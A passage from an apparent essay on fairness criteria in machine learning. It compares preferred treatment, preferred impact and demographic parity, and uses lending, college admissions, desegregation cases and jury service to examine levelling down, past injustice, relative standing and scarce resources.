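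The objection doesn't fully support the fourth premise. It gives a reason not to close a gap by hurting the better-off group, but that doesn't make the gap fair, since it may be possible to raise the other group instead. Preferred treatment also doesn't always prevent levelling down. In an earlier example, the bank ended women's envy by making the men's rule stricter, so twenty men lost their loans and no woman gained one. Preferred impact protects better against this, because it doesn't let any group fall below the baseline.

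#### Past injustice

Whether a group is "no worse off" depends on what its situation is compared with. Preferred treatment takes people's present incomes as given, so it can miss the effects of past discrimination.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* gives the example of a college that admits only people with a degree from an all-male school. Dropping the requirement takes an advantage away from men, and the paper defends this as removing an arbitrary barrier. The requirement satisfies preferred treatment because both sexes face the same rule.

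Preferred impact does better here, at least if the baseline equalises approval rates across all applicants. An equal opportunity baseline would reproduce any injustice in the labels. Even a minimum approval rate does not give anyone the income or education they missed, and loans to people who cannot repay may leave them poorer still.

#### Relative standing

Having less than others can harm people even when they have as much as before. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the suit that Rouzer describes put the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans at 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Suppose a bank approves more mortgages for white applicants and no fewer for Black applicants. If the new buyers bid up house prices, a Black family with the same chance of a mortgage as before can afford less with the loan. Neither preference condition accounts for this harm, because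 each depends only on a group's own approvals.

Social standing matters apart from money, but equal results do not always protect it. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them to Black and white residents alike, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and his co-authors argue that such decisions express contempt for the excluded group and so deepen the inequality between the groups. They contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents took that as support. The two decisions had opposite meanings, but comparing approval rates would not distinguish them because both withdrew a benefit from everyone.

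The Oregon case suggests a use for levelling down in machine learning. A developer could temporarily hold back a model's performance for the group it serves best, so that a company has a commercial reason to improve it for the others. For a cancer test, this would mean knowingly missing cancers. The paper concludes that developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice, partly because they seldom state the larger goal it is meant to serve.

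#### Scarce places

The levelling-down objection does not apply when the benefits one group loses go to another. If a college has 500 places and admits fewer men, it can admit more women. When the number of places is fixed and the baseline fills them all, preferred impact amounts to demographic parity.

Money can be scarce in the same way. Men's sports teams at some US colleges have historically received far more funding than women's teams, and most colleges could not afford to fund every team at the men's level. Giving women a fair share then means cutting some of the men's funding. A classifier usually has no information about such limits, so a result that seems to leave nobody worse off may be unaffordable.

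### Where equality is the aim

Zafar and colleagues concede in both their introduction and conclusion that parity may sometimes be the eventual goal and the better standard, but they do not say when.

Jury service is plausibly a case where satisfying each group's preferences is not enough. Many people would rather not be called, so a group's preferences are a poor guide to how often its members should serve. If a court called one ethnic group half as often as another, the fact that both groups were happy with the arrangement would not justify it. A jury is supposed to represent the whole community, which requires calling the groups at close to equal rates.
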